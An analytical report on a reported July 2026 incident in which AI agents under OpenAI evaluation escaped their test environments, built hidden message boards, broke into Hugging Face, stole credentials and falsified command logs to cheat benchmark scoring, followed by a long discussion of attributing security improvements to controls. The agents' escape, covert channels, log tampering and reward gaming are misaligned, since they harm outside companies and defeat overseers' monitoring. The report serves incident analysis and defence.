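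| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's alerts comes from the company's own technical report, published on 26 August. Three researchers from independent organisations, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but their agreement with the company excluded assessing how well its safeguards and response worked. OpenAI's dates, many of which embarrass the company, are therefore more convincing than its claims about how well its new safeguards would have worked.

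### Why removing the shared login wasn't enough

OpenAI had given many test environments the same Artifactory login. The agents used it to leave files for one another, which required no hacking. On 26 June they also used the login to exploit a flaw that gave them administrator access.

Removing the shared login did not stop the agents, even when combined with other fixes. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed it from new test environments, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents still reached the internet about a day after the evaluations resumed. By that afternoon they had also built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, this method needed no more access than installing a package.

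The July fixes had some effect. Agents tried to regain administrator control of Artifactory on 9 July and failed, and they succeeded only on 13 July, through a different flaw. By then they had been inside Hugging Face for two days, because breaking in required internet access but not control of Artifactory.

The record therefore supports the claim that the fixes delayed a second takeover of Artifactory, but not that separate logins would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Removing Artifactory from the test environments, which OpenAI did only after the attack, would have been much more likely to prevent it. Even then, agents might have found another way out, since in May some had used a separate web-access service to run their own relay on Hugging Face.

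### From one server to several clusters

Hugging Face's design had two main weaknesses: the servers that processed datasets held valuable credentials, and some credentials gave access to far too much.

The agents' first successful dataset made a server return its own files, including production credentials, without running any code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the dataset loader checked remote addresses against an approved list but didn't check paths to files on the server itself. An agent posted the stolen credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the server first returned its settings. Agents began running commands about 11 hours later, and eventually ran them on 41 servers.

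If Hugging Face had isolated its data processing and kept credentials out of it, the same malicious dataset would have revealed little of use. This is one of the best-supported counterfactuals in the case. But the agents might not have given up. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's observation that the agents tried many routes that failed, switched channels when blocked, and returned to earlier leads.

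The agents then spread to several clusters, groups of computers that run and manage programs together. According to noze, one stolen credential gave them administrator rights across several clusters because someone had mistakenly added a shared account to the group with full control. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access in multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

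The same weekend, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, broke into a different dataset server and took its temporary credentials. These let the agent read information about that machine and the programs on it, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Both agents had broken into the same kind of server, but their stolen credentials had very different permissions. This is good evidence that least privilege limits damage, because the systems would have refused the second agent's requests however skilled it was. But one mistake can easily undo the benefit, since other agents had already found a more powerful credential elsewhere.

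The agents also attempted a supply-chain attack on OpenAI. They put a malicious container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files) into Artifactory's cache under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but any new test target that requested the trusted image could have run the malicious one. Requesting the image by its hash instead of by name would probably have prevented this.

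### OpenAI's alerts and decisions

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the agents entered Hugging Face.

| Warning | What staff learned | What they did | Time before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there was disallowed internet access | OpenAI's report describes no action to stop it | About 46 days |
| 27 June | Agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | Allowed the evaluation to continue | 14 days |
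| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, made partial fixes and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 6 days |

Dwell time would make detection look quicker than it was, because the June alert came within about a day of the takeover but staff didn't find the unauthorised administrator account until 5 July. The larger failure was in deciding what to do. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its importance still wasn't clear in early July to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.

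*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) goes slightly further than OpenAI's report, which says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Whether that response would have prevented the breach depends on what staff would have done.

If OpenAI had stopped these evaluations on 27 June and restarted them only in an environment with no route to the internet, this attack would almost certainly not have happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations launched on or after 7 July. A short pause would not have been enough. OpenAI paused the evaluations in early July, and the agents got out again after the partial fixes.

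The alert on 19 July came too late to help Hugging Face, and the agents, by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, continued while staff investigated. They used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

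OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its new monitors find something concerning. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are meant to pause the activity. Under these limits, the 19 July alert would have led to a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the recorded theft of the secrets. This assumes that pausing the evaluations would have stopped the agents and that nobody would have wrongly dismissed the alert.

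### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's monitoring led to the end of the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security records, and the compromise became apparent when the system connected several signals. But about 58 hours passed between the agents receiving the first server's settings, early on Saturday, and their last recorded action, on Monday afternoon.

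The public accounts differ on how much of this delay came before detection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday. But on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. The company was slow to contain the attack if it detected it on Saturday, and slow to recognise it if it did so on Monday.

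noze reports that several security tools had produced signals, but that Hugging Face had not raised the priority of the alerts as it should have. Afterwards, the company changed its system so that a serious alert would page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The daily counts give a rough idea of what faster paging could have achieved. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents:

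| Day | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

Cutting off the agents at midnight on Saturday would have prevented most of their final 5,022 actions (29% of the total) and stopped them from downloading four private code repositories early on Monday. But by Saturday evening they had already stolen many credentials, including a key to the company's private network, so Hugging Face would still have had to replace those credentials.

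The record therefore supports the claim that a quick response on Saturday would have reduced the damage, but it doesn't show that the new paging system would have led to a quick response. Hugging Face hasn't published the time of its first strong signal, and fast paging doesn't help if the system gives the alert a low priority.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's most useful logs came from a third party's online workspace for running code, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base while stopping the intrusion. It then matched them with its own records of dataset processing and other systems.

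Language models analysed the combined records. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody repeated the work by hand for comparison. A full account took longer, with the detailed timeline coming out on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the campaign and its description of the affected datasets.

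The investigators first tried to analyse the attack commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. Other companies could avoid a similar delay by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

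Investigators had to decode the logs to find most of the exposed secrets, because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of the data they sent. A simple search found only 25% of the secrets identified after decoding, according to noze. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, the rest could have remained usable. In practice, it also began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

Other logs helped the company narrow its estimate of the damage. Network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy of one internal database, and published packages and container images still had the expected hashes. The company concluded that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark.

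But Hugging Face's own logs provided only part of the evidence for the reconstruction. Investigators also used logs from the agents' base and would have had less evidence without them. The company hasn't published how many of the 17,613 actions also appeared in its own logs. The agents controlled the machine that held the base's logs, so they could have altered or deleted some of them.

This risk is real, because agents in the same incident tampered with records at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 96 that an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples were small tests, but they warned that more careful tampering would be harder to notice. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see,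 which is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' findings.

The companies' records also differ on timing. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's account, agents were running commands with full control of the outside base from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first confirmed full control to 11:34. Different standards for "confirmed" may explain part of the gap.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that a threat-intelligence service retrieved from two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. The uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so they can corroborate part of Saturday's activity but little else.

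The agents' written reasoning helped show what they wanted, which records of their actions couldn't settle. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

Logs also helped to identify the attacker, though slowly. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. There is evidence that logs improved the clean-up and helped to link the two investigations, but not that they shortened the intrusion.

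### What the companies changed

| Area | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Closed both routes through dataset processing, stopped programs in its cluster from reaching the service that supplies cloud credentials, and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run | Removed Artifactory from these test environments, and is moving risky code into virtual machines with two independent layers of network limits |
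| Monitoring | Pages a responder within minutes for serious alerts, on any day | Monitors models' written reasoning in more training and testing, and pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts |
| Response | Replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt compromised machines | Is building tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once, and setting out who can order a pause |

OpenAI is also developing automated attacks on its own test environments to check that the controls keep working as the systems change. These attacks would test the July fixes without waiting for another incident. Neither company has published measurements of how much its changes reduce successful attacks.

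### OpenAI's tests on a known attack

OpenAI tested some safeguards that it uses in its products but had left out of these evaluations. One is auto-review, in which a second model examines an agent's riskier actions before they run, then blocks them or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

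This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of records, the exact detection rate or the number of harmless actions that auto-review would have flagged. Its researchers already knew that the records contained an attack. As with the scanners discussed earlier, a fair test would need harmless sessions and unfamiliar attacks.

Replaying old records also can't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked. If auto-review had blocked an action on 11 July, they might have tried another route, as they did when other controls blocked them. The test is therefore evidence that auto-review can recognise many of these actions, but not that it would have stopped the intrusion.

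In a different experiment, agents attempted ExploitGym again with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product. Their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is better evidence about prevention than a replay because the agents were free to choose new actions.

Even so, one-hundredth of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would be seven, and a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face tokens and the first way to make a server reveal its data. It posted the tokens on the message board, and the technique spread after a second agent reproduced it and posted its own version. A smaller group would probably have made less progress, but cutting the number of attackers by 99% wouldn't necessarily cut the chance of a break-in by 99%.

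OpenAI also says that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is weak evidence that the filters could detect this incident, because the benchmark's tasks require hacking. A filter that blocked all of this work would stop legitimate attempts as well as the escape, so OpenAI couldn't use the evaluation to measure the models' full ability.

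OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It hasn't published a false-alarm rate for this system either. The rate matters because the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would receive 20 false alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue, so an earlier page would have prevented the intrusion only if staff had made a different decision.

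## Attributing a reduction to a particular measure

When incidents fall after a company adopts a control, the cause may be that control, another control, luck, a lull in attacks or a change in what staff count as an incident. The best way to tell is to run the same attacks with the control on and off. Comparing real companies is more realistic, but companies that adopt a control usually differ in other ways from those that don't, and most published studies do little to correct for this.

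### What else can cause a fall

Companies often adopt several security measures at once. After a bad year, a company may pin its packages, buy a monitoring service and improve its logs within a few months, making it impossible to tell from yearly incident totals which of the three helped. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared security controls with real incidents. In one of them, 42% of organisations with six basic controls reported an attack in the past year, against 80% of those without. The study didn't report the effect of each control, so it wouldn't help a company that could afford only two of the six decide which to choose.

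Careful organisations also tend to adopt more controls. In another of the 18 studies, 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, and Woods and Seymour suggest that the companies using it had better security in general, which also helped them recover. General competence is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both whether an organisation adopts a control and how well it does.

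A confounder can also make a good control look useless. Banks invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks because they are attractive targets. Popularity probably had a similar effect in the Scorecard study, where better-run packages had more reported vulnerabilities.

Attackers may respond to a control by choosing another target, which is called displacement. If pinning protects one company and the attacker compromises another instead, the first company benefits but the total harm is the same. This matters little to the company's own security team, but a lot to a government deciding whether to require the control.

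Incidents tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if a company's new security measure does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 companies each average two incidents a year, with only luck making one year different from another. In a typical year, about 143 of them will have four or more incidents, with an average of 4.5. If those 143 all buy a product that has no effect, they will still average two incidents the following year, a fall of 56%.

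Monitoring also changes the count itself, as explained earlier, so a company that starts monitoring may report more incidents even as it becomes safer.

Insurance figures for 2025 show how easily a general trend can be credited to better security. *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner, 2026) reports that Marsh, an insurance broker, partly credited better controls for a 29% fall in its clients' claims. But at Coalition, a cyber insurer, the claims rate rose 3% to 1.54%, while the average loss fell 19% to $116,000. Coalition credited stronger security and faster responses for the smaller losses, according to *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (Risk & Insurance, 2026).

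The two groups of customers differ, so both explanations could be right. But Marsh's claims began to rise again late in the year, and its clients presumably hadn't switched off their controls, so something else must have been affecting them.

### How many incidents it takes

Suppose a company has four incidents in the year before it adopts a control and two in the year after. If the control did nothing, each of the six incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The probability of two or fewer falling in the second year is:

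(1 + 6 + 15) ÷ 2⁶ = 22 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.34

A fall at least this large would happen by chance about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 95% fall in the underlying rate to a 3.5-fold rise, so the company has learned almost nothing. Even a fall from four incidents to none would happen by chance 1 time in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

To work out how many incidents would be enough, suppose that the control really halves the rate. Over two equal periods, a third of the incidents should then fall in the second period instead of half. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level (two-sided), the total number needed is about:

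*n* = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔)) ÷ (½ − ⅓)]² ≈ 68

That means about 45 incidents before the change and 23 after it. A company with four incidents a year would need more than 11 years of records before the change and another 11 after it, by which time its systems and attackers would be very different. Twelve similar companies that adopted the control at the same time could record enough incidents in two years total.

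Larger effects are much easier to detect. If a control cut incidents by 90%, about nine incidents in total would be enough to detect the effect. A company can also count something more common than incidents, such as malicious packages that reach a build machine, but then it has to assume that reducing these reduces harm.

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but often they aren't. If one malicious release infects ten teams in the same morning, it should count as one event, or the result will look far more certain than it is. Quiet periods can also mislead. Almost seven months passed between LiteLLM's first and second compromises, but even at a steady rate of one compromise a year, a gap at least that long has a 56% chance of occurring.

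### Splitting the credit between two controls

Suppose testers attack a system many times with different defences in place, and get these invented results:

| Defences in place | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Design controls only | 20% |
| Monitoring only | 24% |
| Both | 12% |

Together, the defences cut the attack success rate by 28 percentage points. Design controls alone cut it by 20 and monitoring alone by 16, which adds up to 36 because some attacks would have been stopped by either measure. If each team reported only its own result, the two would claim more than the whole improvement.

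The credit depends on which defence comes first:

| Order | Credit to design | Credit to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Design first | 20 points (40% to 20%) | 8 points (20% to 12%) |
| Monitoring first | 12 points (24% to 12%) | 16 points (40% to 24%) |
| Average | 16 points | 12 points |

The averages add up to exactly 28. This way of sharing credit, called the Shapley value, treats both defences evenly and is reasonable for dividing praise or a bonus between two teams.

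The 16-point figure for design controls is a bad guide to what to buy next, because a company that already has monitoring would gain only 12 points from adding them. Ratios are simpler to report in this example, since design controls halve the success rate and monitoring cuts it by 40%, whichever comes first. The ratios stay constant only if each defence works as well on the attacks that the other lets through as it does on attacks overall.

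Some defences do little on their own. Suppose a log and an alert rule that runs on it stop no attacks separately, but together reduce the attack success rate from 40% to 30%. The Shapley value credits each with five percentage points, but a company that removed either one would lose all ten. The State Department's mailbox log and the rule that searched it seem to have depended on each other in this way.

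Testing every combination of controls also becomes impractical as the number of controls grows. Two controls have four combinations, but ten have 1,024. A company should group controls that it would never adopt separately and test only the combinations it might use.

Expert opinion doesn't settle which measure caused a reduction either. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, surveyed 30 security practitioners about 20 widely recommended controls. Most respondents rated all 20 effective or very effective. When each could pick up to three as the most effective, no control got more than seven votes.

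### Replaying attacks

In a replay, testers save the malicious package or model from a real attack, rebuild the system it attacked, and repeat the attack under each combination of controls. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the result comes from the controls. SynthChain used a similar approach to compare log sources. The main assumption is that the attackers would have acted the same way if the controls had been in place.

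A simpler version uses only dates. William Woodruff compared waiting periods with the timelines of ten past supply-chain attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked them. A 14-day wait would have blocked nine.

With only ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the seven-day wait would run from 44% to 97% even if the attacks were a random sample. They aren't random, because the list includes only attacks that somebody discovered, and those were probably easier to find quickly.

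insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, argues that the result says little about a world in which most people wait. Attackers could make their code lie dormant for longer, or register a vulnerability in the old version to hurry people into installing the new one. This is a good reason not to promise 80% protection in the long run. But it is weaker as an argument against waiting now, while many projects still update at once and attackers have little need to adapt.

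insanitybit also points out that other controls would have stopped some of the same attacks. The compromise of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, relied on code that could read credentials during a build. A waiting period would have helped, but so would isolating the build. Somebody selling build isolation could replay the same ten attacks and claim many of the same successes, which is the shared-credit problem again.

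The evidence from more recent attacks is similar. Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns*, judges that waiting to install new versions would probably have protected users from the March 2026 compromises of LiteLLM and axios, a popular JavaScript library, since the registries removed the compromised versions within hours. Schneider treats the Trivy attack as different because its redirected version tags could have passed a rule that checked only the version's age.

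Replays are more misleading when researchers invent the attacks. Woods and Seymour describe an assessment of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for five basic types of control, in which researchers applied 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities to four imaginary companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one company. But the researchers assumed that companies installed fixes promptly, and real attackers don't choose at random; they exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities, presumably the ones that work best.

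Researchers can sometimes compare conditions by reanalysing stored alerts, without running anything again. *CauSec* (2026) did this for tools that search source code for flaws. For one tool, CogniCrypt, the effect was much larger after adjusting for confounders than in the raw comparison, so adjustment doesn't always shrink a result. But producing the data meant checking 57,038 alerts by hand, which took about four and a half person-months.

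### Staggered rollouts

A company that can't adopt a control everywhere at once can learn something from the delay. It introduces the control in some teams first and compares the change in those teams with the change in the others:

effect = (after − before, with the control) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose the first group goes from 40 incidents to 24 while the second goes from 50 to 45. The estimated effect is −16 − (−5) = −11, so the company can attribute 11 of the first group's 16 fewer incidents to the control. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels and removes any trend that affects both equally, such as a year with fewer attacks.

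*Using Causal Inference to Explore Government Policy Impact on Computer Usage* (2025) explains the main assumption, which is that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the change. A company can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand, though that doesn't guarantee they would have stayed parallel. If it gave the control first to the teams with the worst recent records, regression to the mean would break the assumption. Choosing the order by lottery avoids this.

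The method also assumes that the control doesn't affect the comparison group, so displacement can make its estimate particularly misleading. Suppose two groups have 40 incidents each, and the control only diverts ten attacks from the first group to the second. Incidents fall to 30 in the first group and rise to 50 in the second, so the estimated effect is −20, although the total is still 80.

Another problem arises when teams adopt the control at different times and its effect grows. Take two teams:

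| Team | Incidents, January–June | Incidents, July–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which adopted the control in January | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| B, which adopted it in July | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The control is helping both teams. But if an analyst uses team A as the comparison for team B, the estimated effect is −2 − (−3) = +1, as if the control had caused an extra incident. The usual statistical model for staggered rollouts includes some comparisons like this.

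*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) avoided the problem in a study of open-source projects that began using Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. It matched adopters with similar projects that never adopted the tool, and used only data from projects that weren't yet using Cursor to predict what would have happened without it. It found that Cursor sped up development in the short term and made the code more complex in the long term. The study wasn't about security, but the same method would work for a security control.

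Waiting periods would be a good measure to study. Tanaka and colleagues found few projects using Dependabot's waiting period, and those projects were probably more careful than the rest. But GitHub has now made a three-day wait the default (Willison, 2026), so many projects have one without having chosen it. Researchers could measure how often these projects installed malicious releases before and after the change. Projects that already waited a week could serve as the comparison group, because the new default didn't affect them.

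Studies without a comparison group are much weaker. In *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) evaluated, in 15 organisations, a method of scoring a company's exposure and choosing controls. Using the method was associated with fewer incidents and faster responses, which they call preliminary support. The method covers everything from installing updates to keeping records, so even a real improvement couldn't be credited to a single control.

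### Randomised test attacks

A company with 200 build pipelines could choose 100 at random, install a control on those, and hire testers to attack all 200. Random selection should spread the careful teams evenly between the two groups. Choosing pipelines at random twice, once for design controls and once for monitoring, would produce all four combinations in the shared-credit example.

If attacks truly succeeded 40% of the time without design controls and 20% with them, testers would need to attack about 82 pipelines in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the extra benefit of adding monitoring to design controls, a drop from 20% to 12%, would take about 330 in each group. Small extra benefits take many attacks to measure, but test attacks are available in large numbers, unlike real incidents.

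The main assumption is that the testers behave like real attackers. They should be free to try another route when a control blocks them, or the test will have the same weakness as a replay. Most staff shouldn't know when the tests will happen, because people who expect an attack watch their alerts more closely. If ten attempts target the same pipeline, the analysis should treat them as one group, since a single weakness could make all ten succeed.

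Few researchers have tried anything like this. None of the 18 studies in Woods and Seymour's review was a randomised trial. Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021), in *Control effectiveness*, used a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people attack prepared systems. Such contests make randomisation easy because the organisers build the systems and can choose each one's controls.

AI agents make such tests easier to run, since a company can launch hundreds of them against copies of the same system. OpenAI's second run of ExploitGym, described in the previous section, came close to this design, but OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and the surrounding software at the same time, so it is unclear which change improved the agents' behavior.

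### Insurers' data on controls and claims

Insurers can pool incidents from thousands of companies, which solves the small-numbers problem. They also have a reason to find out which measures work. The Geneva Association's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026) points out that better security reduces the claims insurers pay, including for damage to third parties, whereas a security vendor's warranty may cover only the failure of its own product. The Geneva Association represents the insurance industry, so it has an interest in this argument.

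The most detailed public example is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. The company, which owns the broker Marsh, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated:

ratio = probability of a claim without the control ÷ probability of a claim with it

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. Here are some of the results:

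| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| A security team or service with monitoring and alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
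| Multi-factor authentication for remote logins | 1.25 | — |
| Multi-factor authentication for administrators | 0.85 | — |

It would be a mistake to conclude that monitoring halves the risk. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, although it acknowledges that companies with one control tend to have others. A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of companies are careful and have a 2% chance of a claim, while the other 20% are careless and have an 8% chance. A certain control does nothing at all, but 95% of the careful companies adopt it and only half of the careless ones do:

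- claim rate with the control: (76 × 2% + 10 × 8%) ÷ 86 ≈ 2.7%
- claim rate without it: (4 × 2% + 10 × 8%) ÷ 14 ≈ 6.3%
- ratio: 6.3 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 2.3

The useless control gets a slightly higher ratio than monitoring did in the real data, so we can't tell from a ratio of 2.19 whether monitoring works.

Some of the real results are hard to explain without confounding. Taken literally, the 0.85 means that companies requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators were 18% more likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan reads this as no discernible effect. But the same calculation produced the 2.19 for monitoring, so it isn't reasonable to dismiss one figure as noise and take the other at face value. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly also had a higher ratio than fixing critical ones quickly, which is strange because critical flaws are more serious. Perhaps only very well-run companies aim to fix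 the lesser flaws within a week.

The hardening result relies on very few companies. Since 96% had it, only 20 of every 500 didn't, and a few claims among those 20 could change the ratio a lot. Hardening probably does help, because studies using other data also found that companies with less exposed to the internet had fewer incidents. Woods and Seymour rank limiting that exposure first among the controls they reviewed and fast patching second, based on agreement between studies and on technical reasoning. That is more convincing evidence than any single ratio.

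The evidence on monitoring is thinner. Outsiders can scan a company's internet-facing machines, but they can't see whether anyone reads its alerts, so the studies of monitoring in the review relied on questionnaires. Marsh McLennan's later analysis, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, again ranked logging and monitoring among the top controls. It also found that companies that practised responding to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Practising what to do after a break-in can't directly prevent one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better habits and stronger controls, but it is equally possible that companies with good habits are the ones that plan.

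These studies are only indirect evidence for AI supply chains. Marsh McLennan's 2023 analysis left out its own category for supply-chain risk, and none of the controls in the table concerns model files, datasets or agent skills.

Woods and Seymour's review also has commercial ties. Both worked for the insurer Coalition, and 11 of the 18 studies they reviewed came from industry. They note that companies are unlikely to publish a finding that their own product doesn't work. However, the review mainly recommends patching quickly and exposing less to the internet, which companies can do without buying anything from an insurer.

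### The 92% claim for Cyber Essentials

In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister went much further, announcing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that the government could now prove that the scheme works. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification, according to the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which helps to run the scheme.

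A 92% reduction is large, but the comparison is very selective. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, less than 1%, held a certificate. These organisations are likely to be unusually careful or to have customers who insist on good security. Companies that get insurance free with a certificate may also make fewer claims than companies that buy it because they expect trouble.

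On the day of the announcement, the government published an independent evaluation it had commissioned, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Because attacks are infrequent and often go unreported, the evaluation used other measures, such as how confident organisations felt. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among 315 users who answered a question about managing supply-chain risk with the scheme, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% hadn't, and 57% couldn't say.

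In 2023, the wealth manager St. James's Place began requiring its partner firms to get the higher level of Cyber Essentials certification. There are over 2,800 of these firms, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. In Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*, a director at the company credits the scheme's controls with reducing security incidents by around 80%.

Because the certificate was compulsory, the fall in incidents can't be explained by careful firms choosing to join. But there was no comparison group, and the public accounts give only a percentage. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether incidents fell from 500 to 100, which could not be luck, or from five to one, which has an 11% chance of happening with no real change. The company may also have introduced the rule because incidents had been unusually common, in which case they would probably have fallen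 anyway.

### Does compliance make companies fix flaws faster?

Black Duck, which sells software-security tools, surveyed 540 software-security leaders and practitioners for *Navigating Software Supply Chain Risk in a Rapid-Release World*. CIO Influence's *Black Duck Report Reveals Software Supply Chains Vulnerable* reports that 45% of all respondents said they fixed critical vulnerabilities within a day, compared with 54% of those with at least four compliance controls. Black Duck argues that putting compliance first speeds up responses, according to TechRadar's *Software supply chain attacks pose huge dangers*.

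The 45% is a poor comparison because it includes the companies with four or more controls, and the published percentages mean little without the size of that group. If those companies made up half of the sample, the rate among the rest would be 36%, and the gap between the two groups would be 18 points instead of nine. If they made up a tenth, the gap would be ten points, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

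The number of organisations following another practice is public. *The Imperative of Software Supply Chain Security* (Apostol, 2025) reports that 275 organisations always checked their suppliers' bills of materials, and CIO Influence reports that 59% of them typically fixed critical flaws within a day. If all 540 respondents answered the question, the rate among the others was only about 30%. The association is therefore much stronger than comparing 59% with the overall 45% suggests, but it does not show that the checks caused the faster fixes.

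Staffing could explain the whole compliance result. Suppose 40% of the companies have large security teams and 60% of those fix flaws within a day, while only 35% of the other companies do. The overall rate is then:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%

If compliance has no effect, but 76% of the companies with four or more controls have large teams, their rate would be 0.76 × 60% + 0.24 × 35% = 54%. These invented figures reproduce both published numbers exactly. Causation could also run the other way, if companies that already fix flaws quickly find it easier to meet compliance rules.

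The survey also found that 60% of companies with automatic continuous monitoring fixed critical flaws within a day. Many of them probably had four or more compliance controls as well, so both claims may rest on the same fast companies. To separate the two effects, Black Duck would need to publish this rate for companies with monitoring only, compliance controls only, both and neither, preferably among companies of similar size.

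This analysis measures how quickly people said they fixed vulnerabilities, so even a perfect version would not show how often attackers succeeded. The survey also found that 65% of organisations had suffered a supply-chain attack in the past year. Comparing that rate between organisations with and without each control would come much closer to showing whether the control reduces attacks.

### Direct evidence for defences at run time

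*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviewed defences against AI agents that can hack, using literature available in July 2026. The 99 sources included 12 peer-reviewed works. Siddik grouped the defences into seven families and looked for direct evidence that each prevented the attacks it was meant to address. Only one family had such evidence, which was using one language model to attack another and find its weaknesses before release.

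Siddik found that defences for stored files, such as safer ways to load models, were more advanced than defences for running systems. The package store flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet affected a running system, and Siddik found no benchmark dedicated to such flaws. Detection and audit logs mainly helped people respond to attacks and reconstruct them, while isolation and limited privileges had been tested mostly in restricted settings.

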